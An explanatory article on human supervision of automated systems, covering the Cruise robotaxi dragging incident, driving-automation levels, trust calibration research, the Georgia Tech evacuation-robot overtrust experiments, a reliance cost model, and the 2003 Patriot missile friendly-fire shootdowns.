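# Human trust and oversight in AI-assisted robotics: who is responsible when people supervise machines they do not fully control

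## Supervising a robot: control, trust and responsibility

Human oversight of robots means that a person monitors, advises or can override a machine that otherwise acts on its own. This supervisor may sit inside the machine, stand next to it or work at a screen in another state. Driverless taxis, surgical robots and missile batteries all have supervisors. Research on oversight comes from psychology, engineering, philosophy and law. Most of it concerns how closely people's trust in a machine matches its abilities, what supervisors can do in the time they have, and who is responsible for harm they fail to prevent.

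People supervising a robot can have very little time to act. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which also hit her. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. Cruise kept staff at screens in Scottsdale, Arizona, to help its cars when they got stuck. Mathews (2024) reported in *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* that the first live video to reach those screens was three seconds long. By then the car's software had classified the crash as a side collision, and the car was pulling over with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet. According to the timeline in The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian*, a 14-second video followed at 9:32, but it showed only the collision and not the dragging.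 Cruise employees learned the full extent of the dragging early the next morning, once the complete footage had uploaded. Investigators never established exactly what the staff in Scottsdale saw.

### What a supervisor can do

Supervising jobs give people very different amounts of control, and a useful test is what happens if the person does nothing. A remote driver has the most control, steering, braking and accelerating from another location, and the vehicle goes nowhere without those inputs. Supervisors have the next most control when the machine proposes each action and waits for their approval. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) presents a home system of this kind, though without a robot, that recognised a pill but recorded the dose only after the user confirmed it.

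With a veto, the machine goes ahead unless the person objects in time. You and Zhou also tested a similar design, in which the system logged the dose at once and offered an undo button. Undo works there because anyone can correct a log entry, but it can't reverse a collision. A veto over a robot therefore has to come before the robot moves, and its value depends on how much time the person has to object.

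Further down, the supervisor watches the machine as it acts continuously, and has to notice when something is wrong and take control. Engineers call this handover a takeover, and safety drivers in test cars do it as their job. Below that, the person only answers requests for help, so the machine's software determines when the person gets involved. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicles, describes how a vehicle that meets a situation beyond its design requests help from a person elsewhere, who offers guidance without controlling it directly. The weak point is the request, because software that has misclassified the situation may send a misleading one or none. At the bottom, the person finds out afterwards from a log or a recording, and can change only what the machine does next time.

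Real jobs mix these roles. Cruise's remote staff suggested routes for stuck robotaxis and also monitored the company's human drivers, raising the alarm if one began to blink too slowly.

In a study by You and Zhou, 53 participants found the fully automatic version of a system less interruptive but rated it lower on trust, autonomy and satisfaction than the versions that let them confirm or undo. The study measured how people felt. It did not test whether confirming each dose helped them catch more of the system's mistakes, which matters most for a robot that can hurt someone.

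### Who is driving

The vocabulary for human supervision of machines is most developed for road vehicles. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into numbered levels. Since revising them in 2021, it has called Levels 1 and 2 "Driver Support Systems" and Levels 3 to 5 "Automated Driving Systems", according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*.

Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human keeps watching the road and remains the driver. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within set conditions, and nobody has to watch the road while it does, although at Level 3 someone must still be ready to drive when the system requests it. A chime that warns of a hazard is neither, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) leaves warnings out because they do none of the driving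 and do not change the driver's job.

The same model of car can be classed at different levels of automation, depending on whether a person is supervising it. Tesla's Cybercab ran without a driver inside a mapped zone, and the US road-safety regulator recorded its crashes there as Level 4. In other tests a driver sat at the wheel while the software assisted, and those crashes were recorded as Level 2. *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report published by Webtekno in November 2026, lists four crashes in each group. The driverless cars were travelling at no more than about 8 km/h. One of the assisted cars hit another vehicle on a Philadelphia motorway at about 85 km/h, and both crashes with reported injuries involved assisted cars. We can learn very little from these crashes about which arrangement is safer, because the speeds and roads differed as well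 as the presence of a driver.

For people outside the vehicle, the important distinction is between advice and control. BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance as information or advice given from beyond line of sight, excluding driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention. It defines remote driving as steering, braking or accelerating from beyond line of sight, or monitoring the road in order to intervene at once. BSI added monitoring in 2023; the 2022 definition covered only someone actually performing the driving task. A person in an office who watches a car's video feed, ready to stop it immediately, therefore now counts as a remote driver even if they never intervene.

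SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), applied the distinction to a driverless vehicle that needs help with a passing manoeuvre. If a remote person performs the manoeuvre, that is remote driving, and the vehicle is Level 3. If the person sends instructions and the vehicle performs the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the vehicle is Level 4.

Robotaxi companies differ in how much control they give remote staff. Tesla lets them drive. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*, citing the news site Electrek in October 2026, reports five collisions after a remote operator took control. In one of them, in Austin, the operator drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators step in, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in February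 2026 that its remote staff only make suggestions, which the driving system can accept or reject. It described one exception, a tool for moving a blocked vehicle forward at up to 2 mph, and said that staff had used it only in training.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal in a United Nations working group to treat "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" as synonyms. The proposal would replace text explaining that the group had failed to agree on definitions.

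### Trust, reliance and calibration

How closely a person in any of these roles actually watches the robot depends partly on trust. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See, two engineers at the University of Iowa, gave the standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust is unnecessary without uncertainty because, as Tielman, Bailey and colleagues write in *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (2026), someone with perfect knowledge of another agent can simply act on that knowledge.

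Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour such as switching the machine on, following its advice or letting it run without intervening. The two often go together, but an operator may trust an automatic controller and have no time to engage it, or may rely on one they doubt because they are overloaded. Anyone who infers trust from behaviour alone will therefore sometimes be wrong.

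Trustworthiness belongs to the machine. It is how well the machine does a given task under given conditions. (Many definitions, Tielman and colleagues note, also ask whether the trusted party means well, which is an awkward question to put about a robot.) Trust calibration is the match between the person's trust and the machine's trustworthiness, and also the process of bringing them together. Both kinds of mismatch do damage:

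| | The machine does the task well | The machine does the task badly |
|---|---|---|
| **The person trusts it** | Calibrated: the person leaves it alone and the work gets done | Overtrust: the person fails to step in, and the error runs on into an accident |
| **The person does not trust it** | Undertrust: the person rejects or overrides it, and loses the safety or output it would have added | Calibrated: the person keeps control or refuses to use it |

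Lee and See's example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They illustrate the opposite error with paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so gave up much of the benefit. Researchers have since measured overtrust directly, with robots that guided people during staged emergencies.

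Lee and See point out that a supervisor can judge a machine correctly on average and still misjudge it in a particular situation. Such a supervisor's trust lacks what they call specificity, which means matching trust to the abilities of each function and mode and adjusting it as conditions change. For example, someone who trusts a robotaxi to drive down a clear street needs to judge separately whether it can detect a person underneath it.

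People who tend to trust automation are not necessarily worse at catching its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. This is only one experiment, and Lee and See call the result unexpected, but it is evidence against the idea that an employer can solve the problem by hiring sceptics.

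### What automation leaves to people

Even perfectly calibrated trust would not be enough if the supervisor could not do the job. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made that case in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about industrial plants and flight decks that people still draw on. The paper starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automated ones.

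Operators take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so they ought to be more skilled than average. But physical skills fade without use. After long enough spent monitoring, a once experienced operator may have become inexperienced, overcorrecting and making the plant swing around its target. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process has been doing. Bainbridge points out that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this feel, but someone just summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time.

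Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argues that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. People also check a machine less carefully after it has performed well for a long time, an effect that later researchers call automation complacency. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

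Speed makes supervision harder. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" for the monitor.

She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic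 systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge made an argument without running an experiment, and her half-hour figure is debatable. Her main point doesn't depend on that figure, because it rests on how the work is divided. If anything, it applies more strongly to a robotaxi than to a chemical plant, where an operator might have several minutes to think. She also didn't attribute everything to trust. At one plant, the night shift switched the process to manual whenever managers were absent. She connected this to the importance of skill to the workers, both for their confidence that they could take over and for their status, though from outside it looks like undertrust.

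*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea of an "irony", a solution that enlarges the problem, to training, procedures and design, the usual remedies in human factors. Instructing supervisors to watch more carefully seems likely to be another example.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The supervisor was in one sense responsible for failing at the task, since it was her job, though it seems odd to say so if the task was impossible. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to distinguish such senses of responsibility. *Hart on Responsibility* lists four: role, causal, liability and capacity. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapt the scheme to machines in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They take mental capacity for granted and treat legal liability and moral responsibility as two separate senses.

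On their account, an actor is causally responsible for a harm if what it did was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for that harm, even if it was not the main cause. Role responsibility is the duty that comes with a job, such as the duty to watch. A person is morally responsible only if they were a cause of the harm, could in practice have acted otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the result. To deserve blame, they must also have fallen short of a standard of care owed to others. Legal liability depends on the law in question. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and the duty covered.

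An invented accident shows how the four can fall on different parties. A hospital uses a wheeled robot to carry linen. A visitor steps out of a lift, and the robot swerves around him and pins a patient against the wall because the bumper switch that should stop it on contact is broken. An employee of an outside monitoring firm is assigned to watch the robot. She is looking at the right screen, but the video reaches her after the impact. The hospital's maintenance manager has known about the broken switch for a month and has signed the robot off as tested. The patient sues the hospital, which pays because it employs the manager, although its directors did not know the switch was broken.

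The visitor helped to cause the injury but did nothing wrong. The employee at the monitoring firm had the duty to watch, the manager deserves the blame, and the hospital is liable. These roles overlap. The manager also helped to cause the injury, since nobody can deserve blame for an injury without helping to cause it, and the patient could probably have sued him as well. The robot is also a cause, but Porter and colleagues hold that a machine can have tasks but not duties, so the inquiry must look beyond it.

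Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability, which raises a question about the hospital's position. *What's my role?* (2024), a related work on safety-critical AI, notes that one can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution, as employers are for their employees. The two claims are compatible if someone must have caused the harm but someone else can be liable for it.

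Porter and colleagues also require that the person be able to carry out the duty. Their example of an unrealistic duty is taking over an automated vehicle instantly. Where employers or lawmakers impose such duties anyway, the supervisor risks becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she barely controlled. Some philosophers fear the opposite problem, a responsibility gap in which nobody can fairly be blamed.

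Responsibility is harder to assign for the San Francisco crash than for the hospital one, partly because there are several things someone could be responsible for. A hit-and-run driver caused the first impact. Cruise maintained that its car could not have avoided the second, but the dragging followed from its software's misclassification. Mathews reported that the company settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit, alleging among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information, which would be a separate wrong by different people. Judging the remote staff fairly would require knowing what they saw and what they could still have done. Cruise interviewed two operators about a week after the crash, but had laid them off by the time the outside law firm investigating the case asked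 to speak to them, so the firm had to work from another employee's notes.

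## The evacuation robot experiments: when people trust a robot too much

The best-known evidence of overtrust in robots comes from a fire that researchers staged at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Participants could follow the robot or ignore it, but they could not stop or steer it, so they were not quite supervisors. Supervisors face much the same choice when a machine proposes something and they have a few seconds to object.

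### The staged fire

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them college students, who thought they had come to read a magazine article and fill in a survey. A brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led them to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled it.

The main experiment had two groups of 13 participants, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers. The robot went straight to the conference room for one group, but for the other it first went to the wrong room and circled twice. Once the participants were inside with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. People who opened the door saw the robot, now lit with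 red LEDs, pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through, marked with exit signs, was in a different direction.

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reported that all 26 participants followed the robot, including the 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those 13 to refuse. According to Ubergizmo (2016), the experiment began with 30 people, but the count of 26 excludes two whom the researchers removed for unrelated reasons and two who never left the room.

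The sample was also small, at 13 people. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had just failed, everyone in a group of 13 would still follow it about one time in 18. The experiment shows that people often follow a robot despite a recent, visible failure, but the sample is too small to establish how often.

The researchers then gave people stronger reasons not to follow the robot. In one follow-up, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. Another, with five participants, used an immobilised robot. In a third, with six participants, the robot pointed towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and most of them did not go back out the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World, in *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside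 it and three left by the marked exit. Subtracting the main experiment from these totals shows that 11 of the 16 people in the follow-ups followed the robot.

Most participants said afterwards that they had followed the robot because they thought it knew more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to mislead people. Few had noticed the exit sign. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other possible explanations from their paper: participants may have sensed that they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The first is more plausible because participants gave the emergency low scores for realism.

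The main experiment does not clearly show overtrust, because the robot pointed to a real exit and nobody who followed it would have ended up trapped. People in real fires tend to leave by the door they entered, even when another is closer, and the resulting crush can kill. A robot that could redirect them would save lives. The argument that people trusted the robot too much depends on what they had seen it do beforehand, and it is strongest for the dark room, where the sample was smallest.

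Automation complacency does not explain the participants' trust in the robot, because complacency sets in over long watches like those of Uber's safety driver in Tempe, and the participants had known the robot for only a few minutes. The researchers worried that participants believed in the robot's stated purpose even after seeing it fail at a related task. This resembles a concern about the names carmakers give to driver assistance.

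A larger experiment has since confirmed that people tend to follow an evacuation robot. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants, some alone and some in groups, followed it. The experiment compared group sizes and robot designs, so it provides little evidence about whether an earlier robot failure would have made people less likely to follow.

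### Why people abandoned the virtual robot

The same group got a different result online. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had participants find their way out of two virtual mazes that resembled an office building. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. Some robots went directly to the exit. Others wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

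In one version, with 106 participants, a $1 bonus shrank to zero over time. In the other, with 129, participants had 60 seconds to escape a maze and "survive". In the survival version, only 31 of 60 people whose robot had failed them chose to use it in the next maze, compared with 29 of 30 whose robot had done well. Whether the failed robot had taken a long route or never arrived made no measurable difference.

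The robot's failure deterred about half the people at their computers from following it, but nobody in the smoky hallway. The researchers argue that a screen cannot reproduce the pressure of an emergency. That may explain part of the difference, but the hallway participants didn't find their emergency very realistic either.

The two studies also differed in more mundane ways. The online participants were explicitly asked whether to use the robot, after reading that about half of people survived without one. Nobody asked this in the hallway, where the robot was the brightest thing in view. Online, the robot failed at the same task participants were about to trust it with again, and they lost the bonus or their simulated life as a result. In the building, it failed to find a meeting room, which wasted a little time, and then appeared to switch into an emergency mode, so someone could reasonably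 think it was built for evacuation. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The explicit question seems a good candidate, given how few people in the hallway noticed that they had an alternative.

The presence of other people probably matters too, and the staged fire had no crowd to compete with the robot. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an evacuation in which the robot pointed one way and a crowd of animated characters went the other. Participants were more likely to follow the robot if it gave an explanation.

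Even online, people could be slow to notice a failure. In pilot tests, Robinette and colleagues tried a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was, then started again. Some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. The researchers dropped that robot from the experiment, along with three others whose failures were too hard to recognise or took too long to become obvious. Their finding that failure reduces reliance therefore applies to failures that people can recognise.

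A staged emergency can show that a behaviour is possible, but it is poor evidence of how common that behaviour would be in a real fire, and no ethics board would allow an experiment with a real fire. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from the same research programme, calls in-person evacuation experiments "a daunting task" and proposes virtual reality as a compromise.

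### How researchers measure trust

Trust is an attitude, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask. Robinette and colleagues asked participants whether they had trusted the robot when deciding whether to follow it. Participants could also answer that trust was not involved, an option included because people in pilot tests had taken "disagree" to mean active distrust. The researchers used participants' choice of whether to follow the robot as a behavioural measure.

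In the survival version, reported trust and use of the robot agreed well, with a correlation of 0.745 in the second round, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the bonus version the correlation was only 0.422. Reported trust fell by 53% after a failure, while use of the robot fell by 30%, and 42 of 60 people kept using the robot after it had failed. Their comments explain some of this. Several were curious, others thought a bad guide was better than none, and one distrusted the robot but trusted its programmers. Another person, in the survival version, reported trusting the robot but meant that they trusted it not to find the exit.

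Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust outside the laboratory. Wagner describes an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it through a secure door. Fifteen of them said afterwards that they had considered whether it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of those let it in. An observer who saw only their behaviour would conclude that those 13 trusted the robot.

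Researchers can also record heart rate, skin conductance or eye movements. They can do this continuously, without interrupting supervisors at work to fill in a form, but the signals are hard to interpret. A racing heart in a smoky hallway could come from distrust of the robot, fear of the fire or walking fast. Eye movements show more directly whether someone is checking the machine, though a person can look at a screen without taking it in.

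These measures disagree partly because they capture different things. A designer trying to prevent accidents should care most about how people behave around the robot, since their behaviour causes the accidents. Anyone judging a supervisor after an accident also needs to know what the supervisor believed.

### What makes people trust robots

In a 2011 meta-analysis, Peter Hancock and colleagues statistically combined the results of early studies on trust in robots. They collected 29 studies, about a third of which had usable data. Trust correlated most strongly with the robot's performance, with a correlation of 0.34.

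They repeated the exercise in 2021 with far more data. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, reports the results:

| What might affect trust | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| The robot's performance | 0.60 |
| Other attributes of the robot, such as transparency | 0.45 |
| The person's ability | 0.27 |
| The team | 0.27 |
| The person's characteristics, such as a general tendency to trust | 0.22 |
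| The task | 0.17 |

(Kalluri gives the number of studies behind these figures as 69 in one place and 142 in another, so they are best read as a ranking.)

It is reassuring that performance comes first, because it means people's trust responds to how well a robot works. The staged fire, where performance made no difference, doesn't necessarily contradict this. A correlation of 0.60 accounts for only about 36% of the variation in trust, which leaves room for other influences such as authority and flashing lights. Following a robot is also a yes-or-no decision, so people who watched it circle the wrong room may well have trusted it less but still enough to follow it.

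### When relying on a robot pays

How much trust is enough depends on what the person could do instead. Suppose a robot is right with probability *p*, and an error costs *L*. Relying on it costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Checking costs *c* in time and effort, and there is still a chance *h* that the decision goes wrong because the checker misses something, so checking costs *c* + *hL*. Relying is cheaper when

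*p* > 1 − *h* − *c*/*L*.

If an error costs 1,000, a check costs 20 and *h* is 0.02, then checking costs 40 on average and relying pays only above *p* = 0.96. Now take someone who believes that a robot is right 99% of the time when it actually manages 95%. They expect relying to cost 10, so they rely, and it really costs 50. Their overtrust costs them an extra 10 per decision. The table compares this person with two others who are also wrong about their robots:

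| Believed *p* | Actual *p* | What the person does | Actual cost | Cost of the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | Relies | 50 | 40 (checking) |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | Checks | 40 | 20 (relying) |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | Relies | 30 | 30 (relying) |

The person in the last row overtrusts the robot but loses nothing, because both the belief and the truth are above 0.96.

In the formula, *h* is the chance that a checked decision goes wrong, however good the robot is, which fits cases where checking amounts to doing the job oneself. If *h* is instead the share of the robot's errors that the checker misses, here 2%, the expected loss from missed errors falls to (1 − *p*)*hL*, and relying on the robot is better than checking only when *p* is above about 0.98.

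Emergencies change the threshold too. If smoke makes looking for another route slow and dangerous, so that *c* rises to 100, the threshold under the original formula is 0.88, and following the robot that is right 95% of the time becomes sensible. That is the best defence of the people in the hallway, but it is weaker because they had an easy alternative, a nearby door they had already walked through.

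### Testing the remedies

Robinette told R&D World that robots need to be able to tell people when not to trust them. A robot could do this by displaying its confidence in each decision. In the example above, suppose the robot with a 95% overall success rate is confident in four-fifths of its decisions and right on 99% of those, but right on only 79% of the rest. Always relying on it costs 50 and always checking costs 40, while relying on it when it is confident and checking otherwise costs 16.

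Showing people a robot's confidence helps only if that confidence is accurate. A robot with a wrong map may display high confidence while leading people to a dead end. People also need to know something the machine doesn't. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested confidence scores with people using an AI system to predict strangers' incomes. The scores helped people match their trust to the system's accuracy but did not make the final predictions more accurate, because people had little to add when the system was unsure.

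Another option is to show people failures in advance, which the staged fire in effect tested under harsh conditions. Thirteen people saw the robot fail and followed it anyway. Deliberate training has worked better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008 that people who experienced rare failures while learning to use a diagnostic aid for a simulated process plant later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Those trainees knew they were being trained and practised the same task they would later supervise, whereas the participants in the fire had no reason to treat a detour to a conference room as a lesson about emergencies.

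A system can also watch for signs of overtrust and respond to them while people are using it. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada tried this in 2020 with 116 people who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. The drone's automatic inspection became less reliable in some weather, and participants could switch to inspecting by hand. When someone kept relying on the drone although they would probably have done better themselves, the system showed a simple cue to reconsider. The cues significantly improved people's choices when they were overtrusting the drone. But the system must estimate its own reliability to trigger a cue, so a robot that fails to detect that it is lost will give no warning. The participants also had time to read a cue and change their minds, unlike the Cruise staff watching a three-second video.

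Apologies and explanations address the opposite problem, people who abandon a robot after one mistake. Wagner's group tested these responses in simulated evacuations with online participants. The robot's messages included a promise to guide better next time, an apology, and an apology that blamed the programmers for supplying the wrong map. The messages repaired trust when they appeared as the participant was choosing an exit, but had little effect right after the mistake. In one comparison, trust was about 23% when the message came right after the mistake and 70% when it came during the choice of exit. Kalluri cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after three failures.

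Restoring trust in a robot is not obviously good. An apology doesn't make the robot more reliable. If a message raises someone's estimate of the robot's reliability from 0.90 to 0.99 while its actual reliability stays at 0.95, it can turn a correct decision to check into an incorrect decision to rely on the robot. A true statement that the other exit is blocked, or that someone has replaced the wrong map, does give the person a reason to follow the robot. But experimenters and manufacturers can script these statements whether or not they are true.

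Much of this evidence, like You and Zhou's study of the medication system, is limited because it more often records whether people trusted or followed a machine than whether they caught its mistakes.

### Is calibration the right goal?

John Lee, who gave the standard account of trust calibration with Katrina See, proposed a different goal in a 2023 review with Erin Chiou. They argued that designers should aim for machines that respond to people as a situation develops, rather than try to maximise or even calibrate trust. They judged success by how well people and machines cooperate and recover from trouble.

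The reliance calculation gives this objection some support. The person in the last row of the table was miscalibrated but lost nothing. Even a perfectly calibrated person could lose heavily if the robot is poor and checking it is slow or ineffective. Improving the robot, speeding up the check or reducing the harm from errors could do more good than correcting anyone's beliefs. Focusing on calibration can also shift a problem to the user that the manufacturer should have fixed.

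In Kalluri's simulation, high trust also did not mean good results. The simulation had no human participants, only software agents following programmed rules about how trust rises and falls. In the scenario with the highest trust, 73.2 in the model's units, teams completed only 33.4% of their tasks. The most productive scenario had the lowest trust, 38.2. These numbers depend on the rules Kalluri chose, but they illustrate why a company can't show that its robots work by reporting that trust in them is rising.

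Still, as long as a person has to decide whether to follow a machine, a wrong belief can lead to the wrong decision, as it did in the first two rows. Kalluri draws a similar conclusion and treats the gap between trust and capability as worth measuring in its own right. Users of Chiou and Lee's responsive machine would still need to notice when it had stopped responding well. Calibration seems worth pursuing where it changes what people do, so their estimates need to fall on the right side of the threshold but don't need to be exact.

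Someone who meets a robot for the first time during a fire may not be able to judge how reliable it is. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites overtrust, along with legal liability and ethical concerns, as a reason to stop using robots as evacuation guides. It proposes that robots keep out of people's way instead. This would give up the chance to save lives with a good robot guide, but evacuees would not have to judge a robot's reliability.

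## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003: crews who could object but not check

In the first two weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Unlike the volunteers in the staged fire, these crews had the authority to stop the system, but it supplied almost everything they knew about a target.

### How Patriot classified targets

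A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van where a small crew watches a display. When the radar picks up an object, the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so directly threatens the battery and its crew. The computer does this by comparing the object's flight path and other characteristics with criteria that engineers programmed into it. One criterion is whether the object answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a coded query to which friendly aircraft reply automatically.

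The Patriot software of 2003 used rules that people had written, not machine learning. It went wrong when the rules were too broad or the data going into them were bad.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes: semi-automatic, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an interception.

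### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and hit the Tornado, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

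The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than 10 seconds. Neither source explains its estimate, and they may have measured from different moments. Even a minute is not long for a crew that would have to contact another unit to learn anything new.

Contacting another unit was also difficult. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no data link to show them what else was flying nearby. The British board thought that with a wider picture of the air traffic, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

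The crew had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Their equipment for the encrypted form, Mode 4, was working, but the Tornado's was not. The board thought a power failure was the most likely reason, and said that some such failures might not trigger a warning in the cockpit. It counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. But a power failure might also have stopped the Tornado from replying in Mode 1, in which case loading the codes would not have saved it.

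The board also thought the classification criteria were much too broad. Engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado coming in to land met the criteria. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

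### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot responded by firing a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US defense secretary, reported that the pilot had mistaken the battery for an enemy missile system.

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, some commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. Their units left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but not fire at it. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost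 tracks" that looked like missile trajectories.

The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, where a ready launcher would fire immediately, and one launcher fired. The interceptor flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, and its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

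Keeping the launchers on standby gave people control over firing only as long as everyone remembered what taking them off standby would do. The tactical director ordered them off standby as a precaution, but the order caused them to fire.

The official inquiry put more blame on the soldiers. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the inquiry found two batteries had mistaken the jet for a missile and soldiers had violated launch procedures. The published summary did not identify the procedures. Hawley maintains that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. Without details of the violation, it's hard to tell how much the two accounts conflict.

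### Trust in the automation

The Defense Science Board reported that Patriot did its main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements were successes and one was a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. The crews therefore had good reason to trust Patriot against missiles, but much less reason to trust it to tell a missile from an aircraft. Lee and See's concept of specificity covers this kind of difference in trust between a system's functions.

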